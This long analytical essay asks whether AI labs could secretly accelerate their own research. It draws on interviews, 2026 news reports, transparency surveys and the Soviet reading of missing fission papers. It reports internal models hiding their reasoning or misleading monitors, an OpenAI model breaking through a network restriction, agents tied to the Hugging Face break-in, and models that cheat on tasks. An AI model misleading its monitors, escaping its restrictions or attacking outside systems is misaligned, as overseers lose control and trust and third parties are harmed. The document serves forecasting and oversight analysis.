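When the author wrote, companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. This might change, partly because a model able to do AI research could be worth more to the company as a researcher than as a product, as Stix and colleagues also argue. Theft would also become more damaging, because a hostile state that stole the model and had enough chips to run it could quickly close the gap with the leading company. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that internal models are prime targets for theft, while the public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see their dangers.

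A company could keep a model internal for these reasons without hiding how fast its research is moving. The author suggests political and competitive motives for hiding the speed. A company might fear that its government would slow it down, shut it down or nationalise it if the public panicked about job losses or catastrophe. It might also worry that rivals would race harder if they knew. Or the government might demand secrecy for military reasons, in which case some officials would know about the speedup but the public would not.

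The same company also has reasons to work in the open. A well-known product attracts recruits, investors want to see growth in users and revenue, and some founders like building in public. OpenAI has long had a policy of "iterative deployment", releasing stronger models gradually so that people have time to adapt. The author expects some of this pressure to ease during a takeoff. For example, a company whose AI systems do most of the work needs fewer recruits, and founders may change their minds if secrecy lets them move faster.

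### What 25 researchers expected

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers what companies would do with models that could speed up AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

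According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. In the results section, only ten of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep such models internal, while four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. Adding the six mixed answers to the ten still gives only 16, and Field and colleagues don't explain the difference. The wording may account for part of it, since "increasingly reserved" is a weaker prediction than "kept internal".

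The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that selling a model that speeds up research would help competitors. Ten people mentioned scarce compute, because chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. A former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six people mentioned security, including the risks that others would misuse the model or copy it through distillation.

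The main argument that a company could not keep a speedup secret was financial, and it also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and so have to show investors growing revenue. Some participants thought no lab could afford to hold a model back while its rivals sold theirs. Seven participants expected governments to intervene, and one lab researcher predicted an FBI raid. Others thought customers in fields the labs know little about would pay well for access, or that staff changing jobs, spies and parallel discoveries would spread any secret.

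Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. They found ten of the 25 through contacts and referrals, and most of the others through papers and workshops on related subjects. The first author alone devised the categories, and an AI model, Claude, helped sort the answers for the charts. Nobody measured whether a second person would have coded the interviews the same way. The study is better evidence of the reasons researchers find persuasive than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues also asked about the release of models, so a participant could expect a lab to withhold its best model but still announce that research had sped up.

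Several participants thought companies would sell weaker versions and keep the strongest for themselves, which would ease the conflict between secrecy and revenue. The 2025 essay suggests that a company in the middle of a takeoff could make small, cheap models good enough to match its rivals' products and use most of its remaining compute for research. Because the company would need revenue, customers would be sure to get something new, but not necessarily anything close to its best model.

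An outsider who sees a company hold back a model can't conclude much about the speed of its research. One forecaster in the study said that keeping very advanced systems internal would be a sign of a fast takeoff, but a company could say it held the model back because it cheats on its tasks and isn't ready for customers. Companies did withhold models over safety problems in 2026.

### How few people would need to know

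A common objection to the essay's argument is that hundreds of employees would know about a takeoff and somebody would talk. The author replies that if AI does the research, a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. To show how this would help secrecy, the author imagines a secret North Korean military project that bars its researchers from leaving for years, gives them frequent lie-detector tests and monitors all their conversations. Such measures are expensive and frustrating to impose on people but cheap to apply to AI systems. A company can record everything an AI system reads and writes, interrogate it far more invasively than a person, and erase its memory.

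The essay then describes how a company might reduce the number of people who know about a speedup. It could replace much of its research staff, especially junior people, with AI and move them to other teams so that outsiders saw no wave of departures. AI systems could monitor staff computers for attempts at whistleblowing and help managers keep likely whistleblowers off sensitive projects. The company could also divide its teams so that few employees knew about all of the research. One reviewer doubted this, arguing that labs respect their employees' wishes and that large companies change slowly. The author considered these objections reasonable but not strong.

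The plan works only once AI can replace most researchers, and research would probably have begun to accelerate before then. The original staff would still be there, so secrecy would be hardest when a warning would be most useful. But even insiders find a small early speedup hard to measure, so they may not realise there is anything to report.

AI workers may also be less dependable than the essay assumes. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites insiders who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or mislead monitors about it. A company can't count on its AI workers to stay out of sight if it can't tell what they are doing. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed an unreleased OpenAI model without any employee having to disclose it.

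Information also moves between companies through friendships and gossip. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the safety group Redwood Research, Buck guesses that joining a frontier company would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The staff he asked gave a similar median. He is unusually well connected, so most outsiders are probably further behind. His estimate is of the information's value for safety work, and the pace of research is only part of that information. If the estimate measured only research progress, a lag of 2.5 months at *s* = 3 would amount to 7.5 months of progress at the old pace.

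Buck expects competition to shrink this advantage in the short term by pushing companies to release models sooner. If one company's AI systems then gave it a secure lead, it could delay releases again, and the gossip might stop.

### Paying for a secret takeoff

The 2025 essay estimates that a takeoff could cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have financed projects of that size before. The essay's examples, which are based on only brief research, include the Channel Tunnel, at about $21 billion in today's money, and the Gorgon gas project, at $54 billion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A company could also raise money by selling older models or giving limited access to customers such as quantitative trading firms, which earn a lot per skilled worker.

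In 2026 Anthropic had enough cash to cover the essay's main case. Its share prospectus showed that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. One of its largest contracts, for computing capacity from SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The cash would cover that contract alone for about three and a half years. But Anthropic's compute commitments total roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. It could probably get through a takeoff of a few months without new money, but would need much more from customers or investors if the takeoff lasted several years.

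Anthropic has disclosed its plans to investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and the prospectus says Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reported a warning that near-future models could substantially automate AI development. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported another warning, that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

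Warnings of this kind are weak evidence that a takeoff has begun. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Lawyers would include a warning about rapid self-improvement whether research had already accelerated or might do so in five years. Anthropic also told investors that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which is more informative because it is specific about timing.

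A commenter on the essay questioned whether investors would find a takeoff so valuable. Cheap models can already do much of the work of expensive ones, so competition might reduce what a company could earn from extra intelligence. The author replied that companies already face strong competition and still attract a lot of investment. The commenter also thought the scenario needed an implausibly sudden jump in ability. The author replied that progress could look smooth inside a company and sudden outside it. If a company releases a model every four months and its research triples in speed, each release brings a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

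The same commenter added that governments might be able to police companies if only one or two could manage a takeoff, and that the evidence so far suggested companies did not favour secrecy. The author thought perhaps three companies might attempt a takeoff at the same time.

### Whether staff could raise the alarm

Employees who want to disclose a speedup may face confidentiality agreements, social pressure and limited legal protection. Even if they speak, people may not believe them. If a researcher posted online that the intelligence explosion had started, readers might dismiss the post as hype because they have seen so many exaggerated claims about AI. They might more readily believe a report that an AI system had caused harm in the real world. Pointing to enormous new data centres would not make the researcher's claim much more convincing, since companies are building them anyway.

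One commenter answered that a whistleblower should bring proof, such as the model's research output, logs of it working alone or a large set of internal messages. The author accepted this and became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers. A commenter also worried that a company could spread false leaks about takeoffs until nobody believed a real one, but had no evidence that any company had done so.

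Named employees have since said publicly that development is moving too fast. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Mills quotes the company's alignment lead, who responded on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The alignment lead is in a position to know the pace of development, but the statement includes no measurement and describes that pace relative to safety work. It could be true even if research was moving at a steady pace and safety work was falling behind.

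Outsiders learn less from resignations unless the people leaving explain what they saw, because people leave companies for many reasons. The 2025 essay notes that even mass dismissals need not cause alarm, because a company could say it wanted a smaller and more talented team, as Elon Musk did at Twitter.

The largest leak of 2026 came on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new models. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

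Two members of Congress took the warnings seriously. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quoted Representative Greg Casar, who said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. But the sources had mostly warned about danger and loss of control, which fits the essay's prediction that people would find harm more believable than acceleration. The article contained no test scores or estimate of how much faster research had become.

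Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to change in June, as they saw more persistent and capable models in internal tests. If he is right, the change took about five months to reach the public in this form. IBTimes UK cautioned that his account rests on personal experience.

### What the leaks and accidents of 2026 revealed

An accident can expose a model sooner than employees do, because the victim has its own reason to disclose it. OpenAI's technical report dates the Hugging Face break-in to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

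Outsiders depend on a company to report an accident that stays inside it. On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model broke through a network restriction. By 25 September OpenAI had said it was pausing work on its most capable models. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reported that the pause in training and evaluation lasted until 1 October, according to safety measures OpenAI published on 18 November.

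Companies also reveal unreleased models deliberately. According to Mills, an unreleased research version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, so a proof is better evidence of capability than an anonymous description. But they can't determine from the proof when the company first had a model that could produce it.

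| Disclosure | Delay | Existence of a model | Capability | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | 3 days for the attack, about 6 weeks for detailed reports | Yes | Partly, in cybersecurity | No |
| OpenAI network incident, September 2026 | Up to 5 days for the incident, about 7 weeks after the pause ended for its full dates | Yes | Very little | An 11-day pause in some work |
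| Mills's sources, November 2026 | Perhaps 5 months, if Curran is right | Yes | Roughly | "Rapid", with no figure |
| Riemann hypothesis proof, 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Yes, in mathematics | No |

These disclosures were good at revealing that a model existed, less good at revealing what it could do, and almost useless for measuring the pace of research. The September incident came closest to measuring the pace, but it showed only that some work had stopped for 11 days. Even a detailed leak about capability would leave the pace uncertain. Suppose a leaked test shows that an internal model is ahead of the best public one by nine months of progress at the old pace. The lab might have tripled its research speed and held its models back for three months, or it might be working at the old speed and holding them back for nine.

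Outsiders could tell these cases apart if they also knew when the lab first had the model. They could also compare test results for two internal models, with the date of each, and calculate the rate of improvement between them. Those two dated results would help a leaker prove that a takeoff had begun more than a description of the lab's most impressive model would.

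## How Soviet physicists read the silence about fission

When scientists stop publishing on a subject, outsiders may suspect that the work has continued in secret. In the best-known example, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed in 1942 that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. But Soviet spies had reported on British and American work months earlier, and parts of the popular story rest on later retellings.

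### The discovery of spontaneous fission

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into smaller ones. At the end of 1938, researchers in Germany found that neutrons could split uranium. Each fission releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough of them do, they sustain a chain reaction, which could drive a power plant or a bomb.

Soviet physicists knew many of the people doing this research. According to *АТОМНАЯ ЭРА*, a history based on the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, they held five conferences on nuclear physics between 1933 and 1940. Frédéric Joliot and Victor Weisskopf attended the first, and Rudolf Peierls attended the second. All three later had to decide whether to keep fission research secret.

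In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak were studying neutrons from uranium in Leningrad, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* reports that their detector kept registering fissions after they removed the neutron source. Some uranium nuclei were splitting by themselves. Cosmic rays might have caused the signal, so Kurchatov insisted on a control experiment. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina write in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (2025) that the two men ran it at night in a Moscow metro station, where the ground above blocked the rays.

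They announced the discovery in *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. They had good reason to expect a response, because according to *Time*, skilled American experimenters had long tried and failed to show that spontaneous fission happens. Normally some of them would have repeated the experiment and published what they found.

### How American physicists stopped publishing

American physicists had first tried to restrict publication a year earlier. Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, traces the attempt to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York. In early 1939 Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships send fission papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but have the printing delayed. Cooperating laboratories would exchange the manuscripts privately. British physicists promised support,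 but Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because it doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. In April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began to hold back fission papers, but Americans went on publishing. On 15 June 1940 *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made the new element neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They did not realise that this was the first step towards plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Other physicists did, and some as far away as Britain protested.

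Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart says he acted around the beginning of June. By that summer the committee controlled American publication on fission. It passed sensitive papers to a small circle of researchers and let journals publish harmless ones.

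APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium to *Physical Review* in January and March 1941, but the journal did not print them until April 1946. The letters were among 18 withheld items that the journal's editor listed that spring.

Kovalchuk and colleagues exaggerate when they write that all publications on atomic subjects disappeared from the end of 1940. A bibliography reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2015) lists a 1941 paper on splitting uranium with alpha particles, and German papers on fission from 1941 and 1943, one of them about spontaneous fission. Germany had a secret uranium programme at the time, so a country could run one and still let its physicists publish.

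### Flerov's search and his letters

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Soviet nuclear research largely stopped. Flerov joined the forces and trained as a bomber engineer. He got leave to give a seminar in Kazan, where he argued for restarting the uranium work. One physicist in the audience remembered his argument as serious and well founded, but the seminar led to no decision.

Accounts agree that he next looked through foreign journals and found nothing on fission, but they differ on how this happened. Linda Hall Library describes a deliberate search by a specialist who wanted to keep up with his field. In Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, new foreign journals reach him by chance. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* describes him browsing them for his current research in April 1942, although he was then in the army.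 These are late retellings, and some details are plainly wrong. For example, Linda Hall Library lists *Physical Review Letters* among the journals he searched, which did not exist until 1958.

Most plausibly, he hoped to find a reply to his own discovery. JF Ptak Science Books relays a recollection from the American physicist Herbert York. Igor Golovin, a Soviet physicist, had told York that the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans had a secret project. This account is third-hand, but it fits the dates. Flerov and Petrzhak's letter appeared in the volume of *Physical Review* immediately after the one containing McMillan and Abelson's. They published just as the Americans were stopping, so any reply would have had to pass Breit's committee.

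The letters Flerov wrote in 1942 are better documented. According to the Nuclear Museum, he argued in a letter to Kurchatov that a chain reaction with fast neutrons was possible. He included pages of calculations and a sketch of a gun-type bomb, in which an explosive charge drives one piece of nuclear material into another. Kurchatov did not answer. Flerov then wrote to Stalin, asking for a meeting on nuclear research. He warned that if the West built a bomb first, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. *Soviet nuclear espionage* dates this letter to April and says that Flerov told Stalin in it about the missing papers. The Nuclear Museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

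### What Soviet intelligence had already reported

Two Soviet services were collecting information on foreign nuclear research: the NKVD, the security service under Lavrentiy Beria, and the GRU, or military intelligence. *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия* (Zhang, 2023) uses published archival documents to reconstruct what they knew. By early October 1941, the NKVD had details of the British uranium committee's meetings, including estimates of a bomb's power and how much uranium it would need. It also knew that the committee wanted to start building a uranium plant immediately. The GRU had learned of a British research group and of Canadian plans for production.

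| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1940 | Soviet intelligence officers receive orders to look for nuclear weapons work in Britain and the United States |
| July to early October 1941 | The GRU and NKVD report on the British programme |
| End of 1941 | Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviet Union, warns that the United States has started a project |
| March 1942 | Beria prepares a report for Stalin but does not send it |
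| April 1942 | Flerov writes to Stalin |
| 28 September 1942 | The State Defence Committee orders the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report on whether a bomb is possible |
| 6 October 1942 | Beria's report goes to Stalin |
| 27 November 1942 | Kurchatov reviews the intelligence and concludes that the Soviet Union is behind in every area of uranium research |
| 11 February 1943 | A second order makes Kurchatov scientific head of the work |
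| 12 April 1943 | The Academy founds Laboratory No. 2, which goes on to develop the Soviet bomb |

The spies had much better information than Flerov, but for about a year it had little effect. After the first reports, an NKVD official named Kravchenko proposed a commission of leading nuclear scientists. Beria feared a quarrel with Britain, by then an ally, and did not pursue the idea. The services kept almost all of the material to themselves, so the physicists who could judge it had not seen it. From May 1942 the GRU asked the Academy of Sciences whether the foreign research was genuine. The Academy replied that it had no information on nuclear physics abroad and thought a weapon unlikely during the war.

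### How much the letters mattered

Historians disagree about Flerov's influence. *Soviet nuclear espionage* gives him the largest role, claiming that Stalin doubted the NKVD's reports until Flerov's letter changed his mind. This is hard to accept because the September order came five months after the letter, and there is no firm evidence that Stalin read it.

Zhang gives most of the credit to Sergei Kaftanov, who handled science for the State Defence Committee (the body running the war), and Vyacheslav Molotov, its deputy chairman. Both knew something of the foreign work through intelligence. In the spring of 1942 Kaftanov obtained a captured German officer's notebook containing calculations for an atomic bomb, and he passed the information to Stalin. Zhang writes that Kaftanov took the matter more seriously that autumn because of a letter suggesting that the West had begun work on a bomb.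 Zhang names the letter's writer as G. N. Krylov, apparently a mistake for G. N. Flerov. Kovalchuk and colleagues also credit scientists and intelligence together, writing that the leadership listened to several scientists whose opinions intelligence supported.

Earlier appeals from scientists had failed. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged the government to organise work on the military use of atomic energy. Maslov and his colleagues had already submitted designs for a bomb and for machines to separate the uranium it required. One of those colleagues, Shpinel', recalled in *Remarks on the paper by G A Goncharov and L D Ryabev* (2002) that the government made no decision. Maslov had no evidence of a foreign bomb project to cite, but Beria had such evidence in late 1941 and still did nothing.

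Flerov's warnings therefore probably helped, mainly through Kaftanov, but they did not start the Soviet bomb project on their own. Beria's report did not start it either, since it reached Stalin eight days after the order. The absence of fission papers was evidence independent of the spies' sources, so it could have made officials less worried that the spies' reports were false. It is unknown how much weight anyone gave it for that reason.

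### Why the inference worked

Flerov's influence is a separate matter from the quality of his reasoning. To judge the reasoning, compare the chance of silence if a secret project exists with the chance of silence if none does:

likelihood ratio = P(silence | secret project) / P(silence | no secret project)

Suppose the chance of silence about fission is 0.9 if there is a secret project and 0.05 if there isn't. Silence then multiplies the odds of a secret project by 18, so an observer who had put the chance of one at 10 percent would raise it to about 67 percent. These values are illustrative, since nobody can measure them for 1942.

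The second number can be small only if papers would otherwise have kept coming. In January 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner published a review citing nearly a hundred fission papers from the preceding twelve months. If a fifth of these were American, a reader would expect about 20 American papers a year. When papers appear independently at a steady rate and *n* are due, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*n*). With three papers due, it is about 5 percent. With 20 due, it is about two in a billion, so bad luck could not explain an empty year. Something must have stopped many authors at once. (The same test works less well on AI companies, which choose what to publish even in ordinary times.)

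The sudden stop also made it unlikely that researchers had lost interest. Interest in a subject usually fades gradually, and fission still had important open questions, including one that Flerov had just raised. He knew which experiments should have come next and who had the equipment to do them. Someone from another field might not have noticed that anything was missing.

The war was the strongest innocent explanation for the silence. A wartime item in *Time* reported "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, meant to keep even indirectly useful data from the enemy. So little open research remained that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Physicists were also moving to other military work. By 1942, fission papers might have become scarce even if nobody was building a bomb. The table shows how much this matters to an observer who starts with a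 probability of one in ten.

| Chance of silence with a project | Chance of silence without one | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a project after seeing silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |

Comparing fission with other subjects helps estimate the effect of the war. If every branch of physics shrinks at the same time and by the same amount, the missing fission papers are weak evidence of anything specific to fission. The evidence is stronger if fission papers disappear first. American physicists began withholding them in mid-1940, about a year and a half before the United States entered the war, so a reader who noticed the date had stronger evidence than one who knew only that there were no fission papers in 1942.

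The second row of the table allows for secret projects that let some papers through, as Germany's did. This possibility matters even more when a field is still publishing, because it can make continued publication weak evidence against a secret project, even though silence can be strong evidence for one. If half of all secret projects allow publication, and a field without one keeps publishing 95 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio for continued publication is 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. The observer's estimate of the probability of a secret project then falls only from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

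### What the missing papers could not reveal

Flerov could not learn the size of the American project from the journals. When Breit's committee began its work, physicists were censoring themselves without any government involvement, and the official uranium committee was almost inactive. Anyone who inferred a huge bomb project in the summer of 1940 would have been wrong. Two years later the project was far larger, but fission was just as absent from the journals. Readers could not follow the project's progress either. The journals had already stopped covering fission when Enrico Fermi achieved the first chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, so his success caused no visible change in them.

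The methods also stayed hidden. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Szilard wanted the result kept secret. Fermi objected angrily, but an administrator at Columbia University persuaded him to withhold it. German physicists later made their own measurements and wrongly rejected carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

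Turner also withheld a paper in 1940, in which he predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would undergo fission. Soviet scientists had considered ordinary uranium useless for a bomb. According to Zhang, they learned about plutonium from intelligence at the end of 1942, and Kurchatov did not analyse how it forms until March 1943. They could at most have inferred from the missing papers that there was something to look for.

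Published papers can reveal far more, as American analysts later found. The first Soviet bomb test in 1949 surprised many American officials, although Soviet scientific journals had been on the shelves of the Library of Congress for years. After the test, Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US Air Force, read those journals. *Time* reported that they could reconstruct what equipment Soviet laboratories had, which measurements Soviet physicists had made and how advanced those physicists were by 1940.

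Flerov's warning also came late. He wrote to Stalin about 22 months after American censorship began, and the Soviet order to resume research came another five months later. Some delay was unavoidable, because nobody can notice that a paper is missing until it should have appeared. The rest came from the war, the small number of people able to recognise that papers were missing, and the government's slowness to act even on its own spies' reports.

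## What AI labs publish and what their silence shows

Flerov could learn something from missing fission papers because American physicists had published so many before. AI labs offer no such contrast, because years ago they stopped describing how they train their best models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training) and described its training data. In March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. When labs began to report in 2026 that AI was making their research much faster, they had already been withholding such details for about three years.

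### Counting papers

The available counts of labs' papers, the obvious measure of their openness, are patchy. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* describes a broad count that John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues posted in July 2026, before peer review. They found that 166 of 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion had never led a research paper. In 2025 the 317 companies led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, or about one in a thousand. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more papers.

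These figures show that AI startups publish little, but not that they publish less than before. The Chinese journalist 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that the team found 2,077 papers and preprints, counting only those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. If the 950 papers from 2025 meet the same definition, nearly half of the total appeared in that year. The growing number of AI companies may explain much of this, but there is no sign of a recent fall. The count leaves out the blog posts and technical reports in which many companies now announce their work. It also excludes Google DeepMind, because it covers only private companies.

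*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by six American universities and five companies, including DeepMind. Of these, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means making them behave as intended. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counted 59 posts listed on OpenAI's website since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers on DeepMind's since 2023. The lists start in different years and mix blog posts with papers, so they can't be used to rank the labs by openness. None of these counts extends into 2026, so a fall in publishing that began then would not appear in them.

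The best evidence that a lab has become more secretive comes from DeepMind researchers who spoke to the *Financial Times* in early 2025. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One said they could not imagine the lab now publishing its work on the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

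Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays claims that DeepMind also held back findings that made Google's models look weak and findings about flaws in OpenAI's. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers refused to allow some papers to be published. These accounts all come from the same newspaper report, and the number of papers affected is unknown.

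### What the transparency surveys measure

Surveys of what companies disclose about their models give clearer evidence of a decline. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* covers 102 notable models from 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 81 and released it as open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand from around the world, so these numbers describe the whole field, not just the frontier labs.

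In the same survey, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. These figures probably understate the real growth in model size, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most expensive models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of what AI labs publish. It asks 100 questions about the main model of each of 13 companies, as of May 2025, and gives a point for each adequate public answer. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89 percent of the time, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score rose from 37 in the first survey, in 2023, to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025.

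That fall overstates the change in the companies' behaviour. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and many of the others became stricter. The survey also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half (Stanford University, 2025). Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Google's by 6, which stricter questions alone could explain. OpenAI's fell by 14 and Meta's by 29. Some of the decline is real, since Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, stopped disclosing its training compute.

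The scores for individual topics are more informative about a possible takeoff than the average is. The table gives the percentage of questions on each topic that five companies answered adequately.

| Topic | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | DeepSeek (R1) | Alibaba (Qwen 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0 | 0 | 11 | 44 | 11 |
| Size and content of training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
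| Basic facts about the model | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Capabilities | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Release process | 63 | 75 | 88 | 63 | 63 |

### Four kinds of silence

A lab can keep quiet about its architecture and training methods, its compute and data, its models' capabilities, or its own use of those models. Labs have different reasons for each, and they have become more open about some of these subjects and less open about others.

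AI labs are most secretive about their training methods. Even METR, when it questioned companies for a report on the risk of losing control of AI, could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. It had to show how each question bore on the risk that models might act against their developers' intentions, according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by one of its evaluators, who favours opening all AI research to outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all denied using architectures that let a model reason in a form people can't read. But the companies could redact whatever they told METR, and for months only a few of its staff could see and discuss all the answers.

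Labs disclose little about compute and data either. Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer, which mainly serve businesses, revealed how much compute their final training run used. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data. Labs conceal less by withholding compute figures than by withholding methods, because outsiders can estimate training compute from hardware and other evidence.

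Labs have a commercial reason to talk about capabilities, since good test scores help sell a model. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results, but only two released the code and prompts others would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders could not tell how much of a high score came from the model having already seen the answers.

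System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic have grown longer, but they no longer describe training methods. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers when staff first used the model and whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, as well as the usual tests of skill and risk. Google has been less forthcoming. Fortune (2025) reported that Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing a public preview. British lawmakers called this a breach of trust and complained that Google would not confirm whether government testers had examined the model.

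A lab's own use of its models matters most for detecting a takeoff, but the transparency index barely covers it. None of its 100 questions covers when employees began using a model or how much research the model does. The closest is about how a company divides compute among the teams building a model. DeepSeek answered it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on AI's role in their research.

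### Why the silence is weak evidence

Commercial motives are enough to explain why labs hide their methods. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, said that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but AI companies often gain little by disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited the transformer paper as the standard cautionary example, because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid Google for them. Labs have these reasons for secrecy whether or not their research has accelerated.

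Suppose the chance that a lab hides its training methods is 0.95 if its research has sped up sharply and 0.8 if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2. An observer who gave a speedup a 10 percent chance would raise that to about 12 percent after learning that the lab hides its methods. The ratio in the first fission example was 18.

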